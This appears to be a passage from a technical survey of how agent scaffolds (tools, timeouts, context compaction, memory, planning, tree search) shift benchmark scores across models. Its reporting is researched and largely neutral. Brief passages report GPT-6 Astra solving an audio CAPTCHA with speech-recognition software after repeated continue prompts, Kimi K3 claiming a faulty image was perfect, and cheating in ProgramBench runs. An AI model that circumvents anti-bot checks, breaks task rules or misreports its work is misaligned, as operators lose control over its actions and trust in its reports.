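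For those stronger models, typed tools mainly raised the cost. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.5 operations per bash step, and Qwen only 1.15. Splitting the work into separate calls therefore increased Sonnet's input tokens by 20%, while Qwen's fell by 32% because it needed fewer steps. An interface that accepted only Python code shortened the runs of all three models, from 80 steps to 55 for Sonnet, with similar pass rates. But Qwen was even less consistent with it than with bash.

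Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, found a similar pattern for frontier models on office work. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany, which simulates jobs at a software company, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law.

| Model | Benchmark | Typed tools only | Bash-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany | 24.1% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
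| GPT-5.5 | TheAgentCompany | 25.3% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents | 24.2% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents | 23.3% | 28.3% | 29.6% |

The low scores with typed tools alone do not show that typed tools are harmful, because that interface gave the models no way to run their own code. The researchers also had to write the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and a better set might have scored higher. Comparing bash alone with bash plus typed tools is more informative. Adding typed tools to bash changed the pass rate by at most 1.3 points, but it more than doubled Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany, from 264,000 to 569,000 per task.

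## What happens when commands hang or answers are cut off?

A run can fail because of a rule that has little to do with programming, such as the time limit on a command or how the scaffold handles an answer that is cut off. The largest measured effect comes from how the work is submitted. On one benchmark, the same agent and model scored 19.3% when the model had to write out its patch, and 71.2% when the setup collected the patch from the edited files.

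These rules affect scores in two ways. Some help the model solve tasks it would otherwise fail, for example by returning an error message that leads it to the fault. Others only stop the scaffold from discarding work the model has already done or cutting off work it could have finished. A pass rate does not distinguish between the two.

### Returning errors

Errors are common even in successful runs. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds on 300 realistic work tasks and labelled the errors in a sample of the runs. Of 1,400 runs that earned full credit, 403 contained an error. On the general tasks, agents recovered from 89.8% of the tool errors.

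*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how such recoveries begin, using ten pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each pair ran the same model on the same task, once in OpenHands and once in PI, a small scaffold with four tools. The 20 runs contained 192 failures that the agent could have acted on.

The model responded to 180 of the 192 failures without a prompt from the scaffold. The most common response, in 133 cases, was a diagnosis or a targeted repair, which resolved the failure 116 times. Changing strategy was less common but worked all 16 times.

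In runs that passed, agents responded to 81% of failures with diagnosis or repair, compared with 56% in runs that failed. They repeated the failed action after 1% of failures in passing runs and 11% in failing runs. This does not prove that better responses caused the passes, since failures on hard tasks may also be harder to diagnose. Also, seven of the 11 repetitions came from a single run.

If models start nearly all repairs themselves, the scaffold's main job is to give them information they can act on. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* recommends telling the model to reread the file and retry the edit with the current content, instead of just "try again". It also warns against suggesting tools the agent lacks, because this can start a loop of errors. This advice comes from building one system, not from experiments.

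Some models do not adapt even after an error. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B made 69 calls to tools that did not exist in Goose, an open-source scaffold. All but one were for a file-reading tool. Other models read files through Goose's command line. Qwen's mean score was 39 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, but the missing tool probably explains only part of that gap, because the calls occurred on just 33 of the 261 tasks examined. On one task, Qwen eventually reached the information it needed but wrote no plan and left six required files missing.

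Reminders without new information did little in Li and colleagues' runs. Their coding agent, built from the openJiuwen framework, asks the model to check every requirement again before it finishes. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, received this request on 54 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the request did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs they read. On one task, the model spent seven more turns checking its work with its own faulty test, then reported that the image was perfect, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

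### Commands that never return

PI's shell has no default timeout. On Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general terminal tasks, the last command never returned in 34 of PI's 915 runs (about 4%), so the model received no error and had no further turn.

One TUA-Bench task shows how much a timeout can matter. Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image and ran the image editor GIMP from the command line. Its script did not tell GIMP to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. In PI, this was the model's first GIMP command, and the run hung until the 40-minute deadline with no output file.

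In openJiuwen, two attempts crashed and returned errors, then a third hung as in PI. This time the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out what was wrong with its script, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed after 11 minutes. Li and colleagues point out that this was partly luck, because the hung command had already written its output. But the model made the same mistake in both runs, so its failure in PI is weak evidence of how well it can recover.

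A model can also set its own limits. GPT-6 Astra set them on 56–67% of its shell calls in PI, where it got its best scores on two of the study's three benchmarks.

A scaffold with a timeout needs a rule for commands that exceed it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes two options. The scaffold can kill the command, which is simple but loses its work, or move it to the background and report when it ends. The second option suits long builds, as well as web servers, which are meant to keep running.

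A scaffold's messages to the model have to be true. In one mode, Joshi's own scaffold told the model that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, when the command had actually kept running, completed its changes and held up the turn for 45 seconds. A model that acts on such a message may run the command again and make the same changes twice.

### Repeated calls

An agent can also get stuck repeating the same failing call. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, which saves money but leaves the model no chance to recover. In Li and colleagues' study, this rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero.

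Kimi K3 accounted for 48 of the 55. It kept calling the edit tool without the required content. On one Terminal-Bench task, it finished designing its solution, then sent the same incomplete edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

The 48 runs are about 17% of Kimi's runs in OpenHands, so the stopping rule could have lowered its score by up to 17 points. The effect is probably smaller, because some of these runs would have failed anyway. The rule is only part of the cause, because Kimi did not make these incomplete calls in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

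Other scaffolds give a warning first. Fan and colleagues' scaffold sends one reminder to change approach and ends the run only if the identical failures continue. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that tells the model to try something else when a command fails twice in the same way. It also detects when an agent keeps rereading the same material without editing anything. The detector uses fixed rules and no extra model calls, so it adds very little computation.

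### Answers cut off at the output limit

Models that reason at length can reach the output limit before calling a tool, which leaves the scaffold with an unfinished reply and nothing to run. Claude Code then asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found a case where this difference may have made OpenCode fail many tasks. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on 447 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It scored 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. In task-by-task comparisons, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two.

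In 34 OpenCode runs, the last reply was cut off at the limit of 32,000 tokens, and 33 of those runs failed. In 32 of the 34, the model had not changed any files. Claude Code's limit cut off replies in 52 runs, but only one of those runs ended on a cut-off reply, and 69% of the 52 passed. In mini-SWE-agent, no reply was longer than 13,000 tokens.

Liu and Han then tried two repairs on OpenCode, each on tasks that the limit had affected, with two attempts per task.

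| Change to OpenCode | Tasks | Passes before | Passes after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit raised from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens | 73 | 58.9% | 67.8% | 0.076 |
| Claude Code's request to continue added | 41 | 58.5% | 63.4% | 0.29 |

Both repairs raised the pass rate, but neither p-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. With the higher limit, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with cut-off replies causing some failures but doesn't establish it.

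The second experiment was hard to interpret because the problem often did not recur. OpenCode had failed all 41 tasks the first time, but it passed 58.5% of the new attempts without any change. Rerunning only failures normally produces some improvement, but one this large suggests that the same task can hit the limit in one run and not in the next. The size of OpenCode's deficit is also uncertain because it had only one full run with this model on the 447 tasks.

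Another calculation by Liu and Han suggests that limits account for about half of OpenCode's deficit. They excluded every task on which either scaffold hit a step, time or output limit, or lost the run to a technical fault. The deficit then fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code, and from 9.2 to 4.6 points against mini-SWE-agent.

Li and colleagues saw similar differences between their scaffolds. PI ends the run when the output limit cuts off a reply, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them later scored above zero.

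Asking a model to continue can also override a sensible decision to stop. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. PI ended the run there with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio CAPTCHA and received full marks. These messages raised the score by encouraging behaviour many operators would not want.

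### Handing in the patch

SWE-bench's grader needs a patch in a precise format called a unified diff. The first half of the Django fix looks like this:

```
@@ -7,7 +7,7 @@
 
 @deconstructible
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
     message = _(
         'Enter a valid username. This value may contain only English letters, '
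         'numbers, and @/./+/- characters.'
```

The top line shows that this part of the patch starts at line 7 and covers seven lines, both before and after the change. If a model miscounts the lines and writes 8, the program that applies the patch reads on into the second half and rejects the whole patch, even though the fix itself is correct.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mistakes can lower scores. Their benchmark has 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages. They tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent not designed for SWE-bench, with the model GLM 5.1. Software called an adapter gave OpenClaw the tasks and passed its answers back to the benchmark.

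With a bare adapter, the model had to write the diff in its final message. With the full adapter, it edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software produced the diff with Git. In the current version of the study, which averages three runs, the score rose from 19.3% to 71.2%. The share of tasks whose diff could not be applied fell from 69.1% to under 1.5%. The first version's scores, 19.1% and 73.4%, are still widely quoted, including in Liu and Han's introduction.

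Most of the 52-point gain probably came from having fewer patches rejected. With the bare adapter, about 31% of patches could be applied, and roughly 62% of those solved their task. If the rejected patches had solved their tasks at the same rate, the bare adapter would have scored about 62%, which would account for about 43 of the 52 points. This estimate may be too high, because short patches for easy bugs are also easier to format correctly.

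The full adapter also prepared the workspace and used a different prompt, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the patch format. It also does not show that OpenClaw became better at fixing bugs.

### Separating lost work from unsolved tasks

Technical faults outside the model can also make a run fail. The connection to the model's provider dropped in 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Terminal-Bench runs with the PI scaffold. Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures, which they attribute to the scaffold's lack of resilience rather than to the model.

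Long runs have more time to fail. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which Codex played puzzle games for many hours and sometimes crashed or froze. A supervising program restarted Codex if it exited unexpectedly or did nothing for 30 minutes. Restarting preserved earlier progress by leaving the game and the agent's files unchanged. The new session had to work out the situation from them and received no new hints about the game.

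The adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench collects the patch even after a timeout or an error, so finished work isn't lost. This can matter a lot for slow models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which often ran out of time in Dan and colleagues' tests after writing a passing patch.

Sorting runs by how they ended helps show what kind of problem a scaffold has. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) separates timeouts and crashes from runs in which the agent declared the task done but failed the tests. Its rules check for a timeout first, so a run that reaches the 900-second limit counts as a timeout even if its patch is correct.

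## What does managing context and memory add?

Managing an agent's context helps a lot when the context window is small but very little when it is large. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, it raised pass rates on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Memory carried over from earlier tasks has a smaller and less certain effect.

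### Why the history outgrows the window

An agent's history grows at every step, mostly because of tool output. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that file contents, test logs and similar output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent step.

Once the history exceeds the window, the model cannot take another step. A scaffold without context management then ends the run, even if the model has found the bug and is about to fix it. Scaffolds have three main ways to avoid this:

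- Elision replaces old tool output with a short placeholder. The model's own reasoning and commands stay in the history.
- Recall stores the removed output outside the window and gives the model a tool for bringing it back.
- Summarisation replaces old steps with a shorter account, usually written by the same model.

In the Django example, the model might print the validators file early in the run. Elision would later remove the file's text but keep the command that printed it, so the model would have to print the file again to check a detail. A summary might keep the file's path and the two lines that need changing, if the model judged them important.

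Commercial and open-source scaffolds often combine these methods. OpenCode removes tool output older than the most recent 40,000 tokens and then summarises, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). Claude Code also clears old output before summarising, according to *CTXAgent* (2026).

### A staged method, step by step

The fullest method that Fan and colleagues tested uses all three remedies and starts with the cheapest. After each of the model's steps, the scaffold does the following:

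1. It adds the new reasoning, action and output to the history.
2. If the model has asked to recall an old output, it copies that output back in.
3. It protects the instructions and task description at the start, along with the most recent steps. The recent part can take up 30% of the usable window and always includes at least the last two steps. Only the middle of the history can be shortened.
4. If the history has reached 60% of the usable window, it moves bulky tool outputs from the middle to outside storage and leaves placeholders.
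5. If the history is still at 85% or more, it makes a separate call to the model, which folds the oldest events in the middle into a running summary.

If all of a 128,000-token window is usable, elision starts at about 77,000 tokens and summarisation at about 109,000. The thresholds are lower if the scaffold reserves part of the window for the model's reply.

Elision alone is often enough to shorten the history without a summary. Suppose the history reaches 80,000 tokens, of which 4,000 are instructions and 38,000 are recent steps. The middle then holds 38,000 tokens. If 84% of that is tool output, elision can remove up to about 32,000 tokens, leaving 48,000 in the history.

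### Most of the gain comes from avoiding overflow

Fan and colleagues compared four methods with a baseline of no management: this staged method, elision alone, elision with recall, and summarisation alone. The table shows the average gain over that baseline across the four methods and four models.

| Context window | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 points | 9.5 points |
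| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

The gains shrink with larger context windows because fewer runs overflow. Without management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32,000-token window, but only 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token one. No managed run overflowed at any window size.

With the smallest context window, the typical SWE-bench run without context management lasted only 20 to 30 steps, and most ended while the model was still looking for the code to change. Runs with context management typically lasted 50 to 180 steps and went through much the same phases of work. Context management therefore seems to help mainly by letting agents finish.

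Good context management can make up for a much smaller context window. Nemotron-3 550B scored 58.4% with summarisation and a 32,000-token window, close to its 59.8% with no management and a 128,000-token window. At 128,000 tokens, the staged method raised its score to 65.8%, while Nemotron-3 30B gained only 0.4 points.

Adding recall to elision did not improve scores overall. The combination beat elision alone in 15 of 32 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three, and its average score was 0.36 points lower. Models rarely used the recall tool, and never called it in more than half of the settings that offered it, probably because an agent can usually read a file or run a command again.

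Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same with much longer tasks. They saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it, but this did not improve scores on any of their three benchmarks.

### Dropping old output or summarising it

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with two ways of handling old output, summarizing it and simply dropping it. They found no consistent advantage to summarizing, even though it requires extra model calls.

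| Model | Full history | Elision | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Only the two losses for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking were statistically significant. That model has a million-token window, so it probably had little need for context management. In this experiment, the scaffold hid any output more than ten steps old and summarised after a fixed number of steps, however much room was left. Fan and colleagues' scaffold waits until the window is filling up, which avoids discarding useful text while there is still room for it.

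*SWE-Master* (2026) argues that dropping tool output is harmful in coding, because the model must reread files or guess what they contain. The results above do not support this as a general rule. The paper's own alternative, a summary-based method, did not measurably improve the performance of the model it was built for.

### An experiment with a very small window

In *Same Model, Different Harness* (August 2026), Sydney Lewis tested a form of elision that shortens old tool results in stages once the prompt fills half the context window. The four newest results stay complete. Older ones keep only their beginning and end, and the scaffold cuts more from them as they age. In one Django run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

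Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a limit of eight minutes per attempt. The comparison runs used the full history and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window.

| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

With full history, the model solved 59 fewer tasks in the smallest window than in the largest. Shortening the history recovered 29 of them, about half. The gain with a 43,008-token window could be chance (p = 0.06), and there was no gain when the window was large enough for almost every run.

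The same settings also helped three other models in the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

These figures may overstate the effect of shortening alone. The improved version also included the stall detector described earlier and safeguards against faulty commands, and Lewis did not test the parts separately. Lewis had also chosen the shortening settings after trial runs on the same families of benchmarks. All four models were open-weight and compressed to four-bit precision, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

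### What compaction loses

Frontier models lose little on coding tasks even when the scaffold summarises their history very often. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, added summarisation to mini-SWE-agent and a similar scaffold. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, with context limits mostly between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and −3.3 to +4.4 points for Sol.

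In the most extreme version, the model wrote a new summary after every action and kept only that summary and the task. Opus scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0% with full history, and Sol scored 82.4%, compared with 84.4% with full history.

Compaction lowered the solve rate much more in a harsher test. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through, had one of twelve models summarize the history in about 10% of its length, and let the original agent continue from there. On average, the agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it solved 68.5%.

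The test is strict because the agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed, which left no room to redo lost work. The test also compacted coding histories to a tenth of their length, though they averaged only 8,800 tokens and few scaffolds would compact histories that short at all.

The losses depended heavily on the kind of task. The average score was about 74% for coding but 43% for BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. A coding agent's edits remain in the repository, but a search agent's findings exist mainly in its history, so later compaction hurt search. When compaction came three quarters of the way through instead of one quarter, the search score fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, while the coding score rose from 64.0% to 86.1%.

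Coding agents could often continue a task without its history. When they resumed a quarter of the way through with only the task and the partly edited repository, they solved 66.7% of tasks, slightly more than with a summary. When they resumed three quarters of the way through, a summary raised the solve rate by 14 points.

When a summary left out something important, agents more often repeated finished work. Summaries that presented a tentative idea as settled were more common in runs that ended too early.

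A faulty setup can cause similar problems. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which the requested summary length did not fit the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The agents had only a short fragment of their history and repeated completed work, and the average run grew from 22 steps to 30.

Summarizing an agent's context can lose information in ways that a pass rate does not measure. Salle and colleagues studied ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agent may not copy the original, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the scaffold included instructions to keep constraints in the summaries.

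The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not cause it. Fan and colleagues' scaffold avoids this kind of loss by always keeping the original task description, but instructions that a user adds later can still be lost. In 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the user's requirements for the product but 36% of instructions about how to work.

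### Memory carried between tasks

Compaction preserves information within one task, while a memory system stores notes or records from finished tasks and gives them to the agent when it starts a new one. Most benchmark runs begin without this memory, so adding it changes the information the agent has as well as how the scaffold works.

The gains so far are small. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve earlier tasks from the same repository before each test task. They excluded earlier tasks that revealed the test task's solution, and blocked websites that might contain it.

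Without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of 133 tasks that it usually failed. With memory, it solved between 35.3% and 42.6%, depending on which of five memory systems it used and which past tasks that system had stored. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, memory lowered the average slightly, from 94.0% to 93.5%, when the history included unrelated work. If those 50 are typical, the average gain with that mixed history is only about one point across all 344 test tasks.

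Memory could mislead the agent even when it came from related work. The researchers found 115 failures in which memory had visibly shaped the faulty decision or edit. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the code.

*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small effect with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its system turns each past attempt into a note of about 270 tokens on where the bug was, what caused it, and how the agent fixed and checked it. If the agent then fails a test, it also briefly sees the old edits. Over three runs of 99 tasks, the average score rose from 24.9% to 27.6% with the system, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

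Ordinary summaries and complete records of past attempts did not help in that study, even when the researchers supplied the most relevant one. But *MemDev-Bench* found that complete records raised the score on tasks that agents usually failed to between 37% and 40%, and cut the number of steps by about a third. The studies used different models and tasks, and neither the gain nor the loss was large enough to settle whether complete records help.

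Stronger models may benefit less. Of the five models in the *REM* study, the three weakest gained 1 to 4 points from the short notes. The two strongest lost 2 to 9 points, depending on the form of memory. Each model had only one run with each form of memory, so the pattern is tentative. These experiments tested automatic records of past work, so their results may not apply to project notes written by people or to reusable skills.

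## Do planning and search improve results?

Written plans help weak models keep working. For strong models, they reduce the cost of a run with little change in scores. In search, a scaffold tries several actions and returns to the most promising one. This often raised scores by 4 to 10 points in experiments from 2023 and 2024, but it usually cost much more. In a 2026 comparison with equal time budgets, tree search did not clearly beat repeated independent attempts.

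### Plans and to-do lists

In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, a plan is a list that the model writes and updates with a tool. The scaffold prompts the model for a plan before the first action and shows it the current version at every later step. For the Django bug, the list might be "find the validators, reproduce the bug, change both patterns, run the tests". Switching planning off removes the tool, the instructions and the reminders. The model can still plan in its reasoning, so the experiment measures only the effect of keeping a written list.

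| Model | Benchmark | Without plan | With plan | Cost per task, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
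| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Only the smallest model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. With a plan, its median run lengthened from 5 steps to 40, and the share of its runs that ended without an edit fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. The plan seems to have helped mainly by keeping runs going until the model tried a fix. A simple instruction to continue might have had some of the same effect, but the study tested only one form of planning.

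The two strongest models had the opposite problem because they kept checking their work long after they had edited the code. Planning cut the median SWE-bench run from 108 steps to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by removing these checks. Their costs fell by about 30%, and their scores fell slightly, which could be due to chance.

This saving may not carry over to other tasks. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a to-do list to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark. The list held up to ten items, and the scaffold reminded the model to update it after several rounds without a change. Scores rose slightly for both Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the number of steps hardly changed, and input tokens rose by 21% for Qwen and 4% for DeepSeek.

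### Fixed workflows

A to-do list leaves the model free to choose each action. Agentless, the 2024 system mentioned earlier, takes that choice away. *Agentless* (2024) describes three phases, which would handle the Django bug roughly like this:

1. **Locate.** The model reads the issue and an outline of the repository, and names suspicious files. A text-similarity search adds others. The model then narrows the list to classes and functions, and finally to lines. Here it would go from `validators.py` to the two validator classes to the two search patterns.
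2. **Repair.** The model receives the code around those lines and writes several candidate patches.
3. **Validate.** The model writes several tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the program runs them on the original code to pick the best one. It then runs that test and the project's existing tests on each patch, ranks the patches and submits the top one.

The model cannot get lost or repeat a failing call, because it never chooses the next step. However, if the first phase picks the wrong file, the later phases do not check other files.

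Agentless scored higher than SWE-agent when both used GPT-4o, which made it the strongest early argument against free agent loops. But part of that lead may come from choosing among several tested patches, which a free loop could also do.

Later systems gave some freedom back to the model. *PatchPilot* (2025) still narrows its focus from files to functions to lines, but lets the model search the code along the way because some issue descriptions contain little more than an error message. It also adds a review step that fetches related code, since the model often returned too few lines to show the whole cause.

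More recent evidence favours letting the model act for itself. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared two setups on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, with six hours per task in each. In one, the model had to write a complete program in a single reply, and the scaffold ran it and sent back any error. In the other, the model worked in a normal coding-agent session, where it could inspect the data and run code at any point. Two strong open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, did far better in the agent session, and this was the largest effect in the study.

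### Adding one component at a time

Hu and colleagues tested five other additions to mini-SWE-agent, each on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Without additions, Qwen scored 42.88% and DeepSeek 45.14%. These scores appear to be the average share of tests that the rebuilt programs passed, not the share of tasks solved.

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max, points | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points | Change in input tokens, Qwen / DeepSeek |
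|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% / +19% |
| To-do list | small gain | small gain | +21% / +4% |
| Skills | small gain | larger gain | +13% / +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% / −77% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% / +52% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% / −10% |
| All combined | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% / +7% |

The file tools read, write, edit and find files. Skills are written guides to tasks such as diagnosing a failed build. The prompt lists only each skill's name and purpose, and the model loads a guide when it needs one.

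The combined scaffold scored about 50% with Qwen and 51% with DeepSeek, within about 2 points of Claude Code with either model. A few simple components can therefore provide most of what a commercial scaffold adds on this benchmark. The combined scaffold includes the two components that lowered scores on their own. Hu and colleagues did not test a version without them, which might score even higher.

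The researchers attribute the loss from context compression to summaries that omit requirements and debugging details, but the summaries are probably not the main cause. The scaffold was set to compress the history at 350,000 tokens, and without compression the average prompt was only about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, so most runs would never have needed a summary. A likelier cause is that the same component also moves long tool outputs to files and leaves only a short preview in the prompt. With compression on, agents also took 41% fewer steps with Qwen and 62% fewer with DeepSeek, so many may have stopped too early.

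### Subagents

Handing work to a subagent keeps details out of the main agent's context, but either agent may lack something that the other knows.

The general subagents in Hu and colleagues' study followed the usual stages of software development: analysing requirements, designing the architecture, writing code, writing tests and repairing defects. The task-specific ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's and reviewed the final submission. Both sets led to many more tool calls, but only the task-specific set raised scores.

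Those roles fit ProgramBench unusually well because there is always an original program to compare against. The gain may therefore come largely from a testing method that suits this benchmark, and it might not carry over to fixing GitHub issues.

In two examples, the combined scaffold passed more tests than mini-SWE-agent, though it ran the original program less often in one and more often in the other. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 24.7% of the tests, while the combined scaffold ran it 43 times and passed 68.2%. On calcurse, a calendar program, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 3 times and passed 61.7%, while the combined scaffold ran it 45 times and passed 75.2%.

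Brilliantov and colleagues found no benefit from extra agents on 14 MLE-bench tasks. Each setup had 24 hours and was scored by the share of its attempts that would have earned a medal in the original competition.

| Setup | Medal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9% |
| One agent, encouraged to use subagents | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8% |
| Three agents in parallel | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9% |
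| Three agents in parallel, sending each other messages | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5% |

The drop with messages is too large to dismiss as chance. It came mostly from agents choosing the wrong submission. If they had always submitted their best one, their medal rate would have been 53.0%. The parallel agents also shared one machine, so they may have slowed each other down.

### How tree search works

An ordinary agent follows one sequence of actions. A search scaffold builds a tree in which each node is a state of the task and each branch is an action that leads to a new state. The scaffold needs a rule for choosing which node to explore next.

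Best-first search explores the most promising state it knows of. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, used a version for web tasks that works as follows:

1. The scaffold takes the state with the highest priority from a list of unexplored states.
2. A model scores that state from 0 to 1, according to how likely it is to be a successful end to the task.
3. If the score is high enough, or the search budget has run out, the scaffold goes to the best state found so far.
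4. Otherwise, the agent's model proposes several next actions. The scaffold tries each one and adds the resulting states to the list, with their parent's score as their priority. Then it returns to the first step.

Monte Carlo tree search also considers how often it has tried each branch, so that one unlucky result does not rule out a good action. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it to language agents. At each level of the tree, their scaffold moves to the child state s with the highest value of

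UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the average result so far from s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours actions that have worked well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant w sets the balance between them.

When the search reaches a state with no children, it samples several new actions, executes them and scores the results. It then continues from the best one until the attempt ends with a reward r. Finally, it updates every state on the path by adding one visit and recalculating the average:

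V(s) = (V_old(s) · (N(s) − 1) + r) / N(s)

If the attempt failed, the model also writes a short analysis of what went wrong, which the scaffold includes in later prompts.

Suppose an agent has just read Django's validators file, and the search has made five tries in total across three possible next actions. The results below are invented, and w is 1.

| Next action | Visits | Average result | Bonus for few visits | UCT |
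|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: edit the patterns | 3 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| B: write a script that reproduces the bug | 1 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| C: look at the login form | 1 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.47 |

Best-first search would continue from A, which has the best average, but Monte Carlo tree search picks B, because B's average is still uncertain after one visit. If the new attempt through B scores 0.9, B's average rises to 0.70 and its UCT becomes 1.65, so the search picks B again. If the attempt scores 0, B's UCT falls to 1.20 and the search picks C, which now has a UCT of 1.54.

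### What the first experiments found

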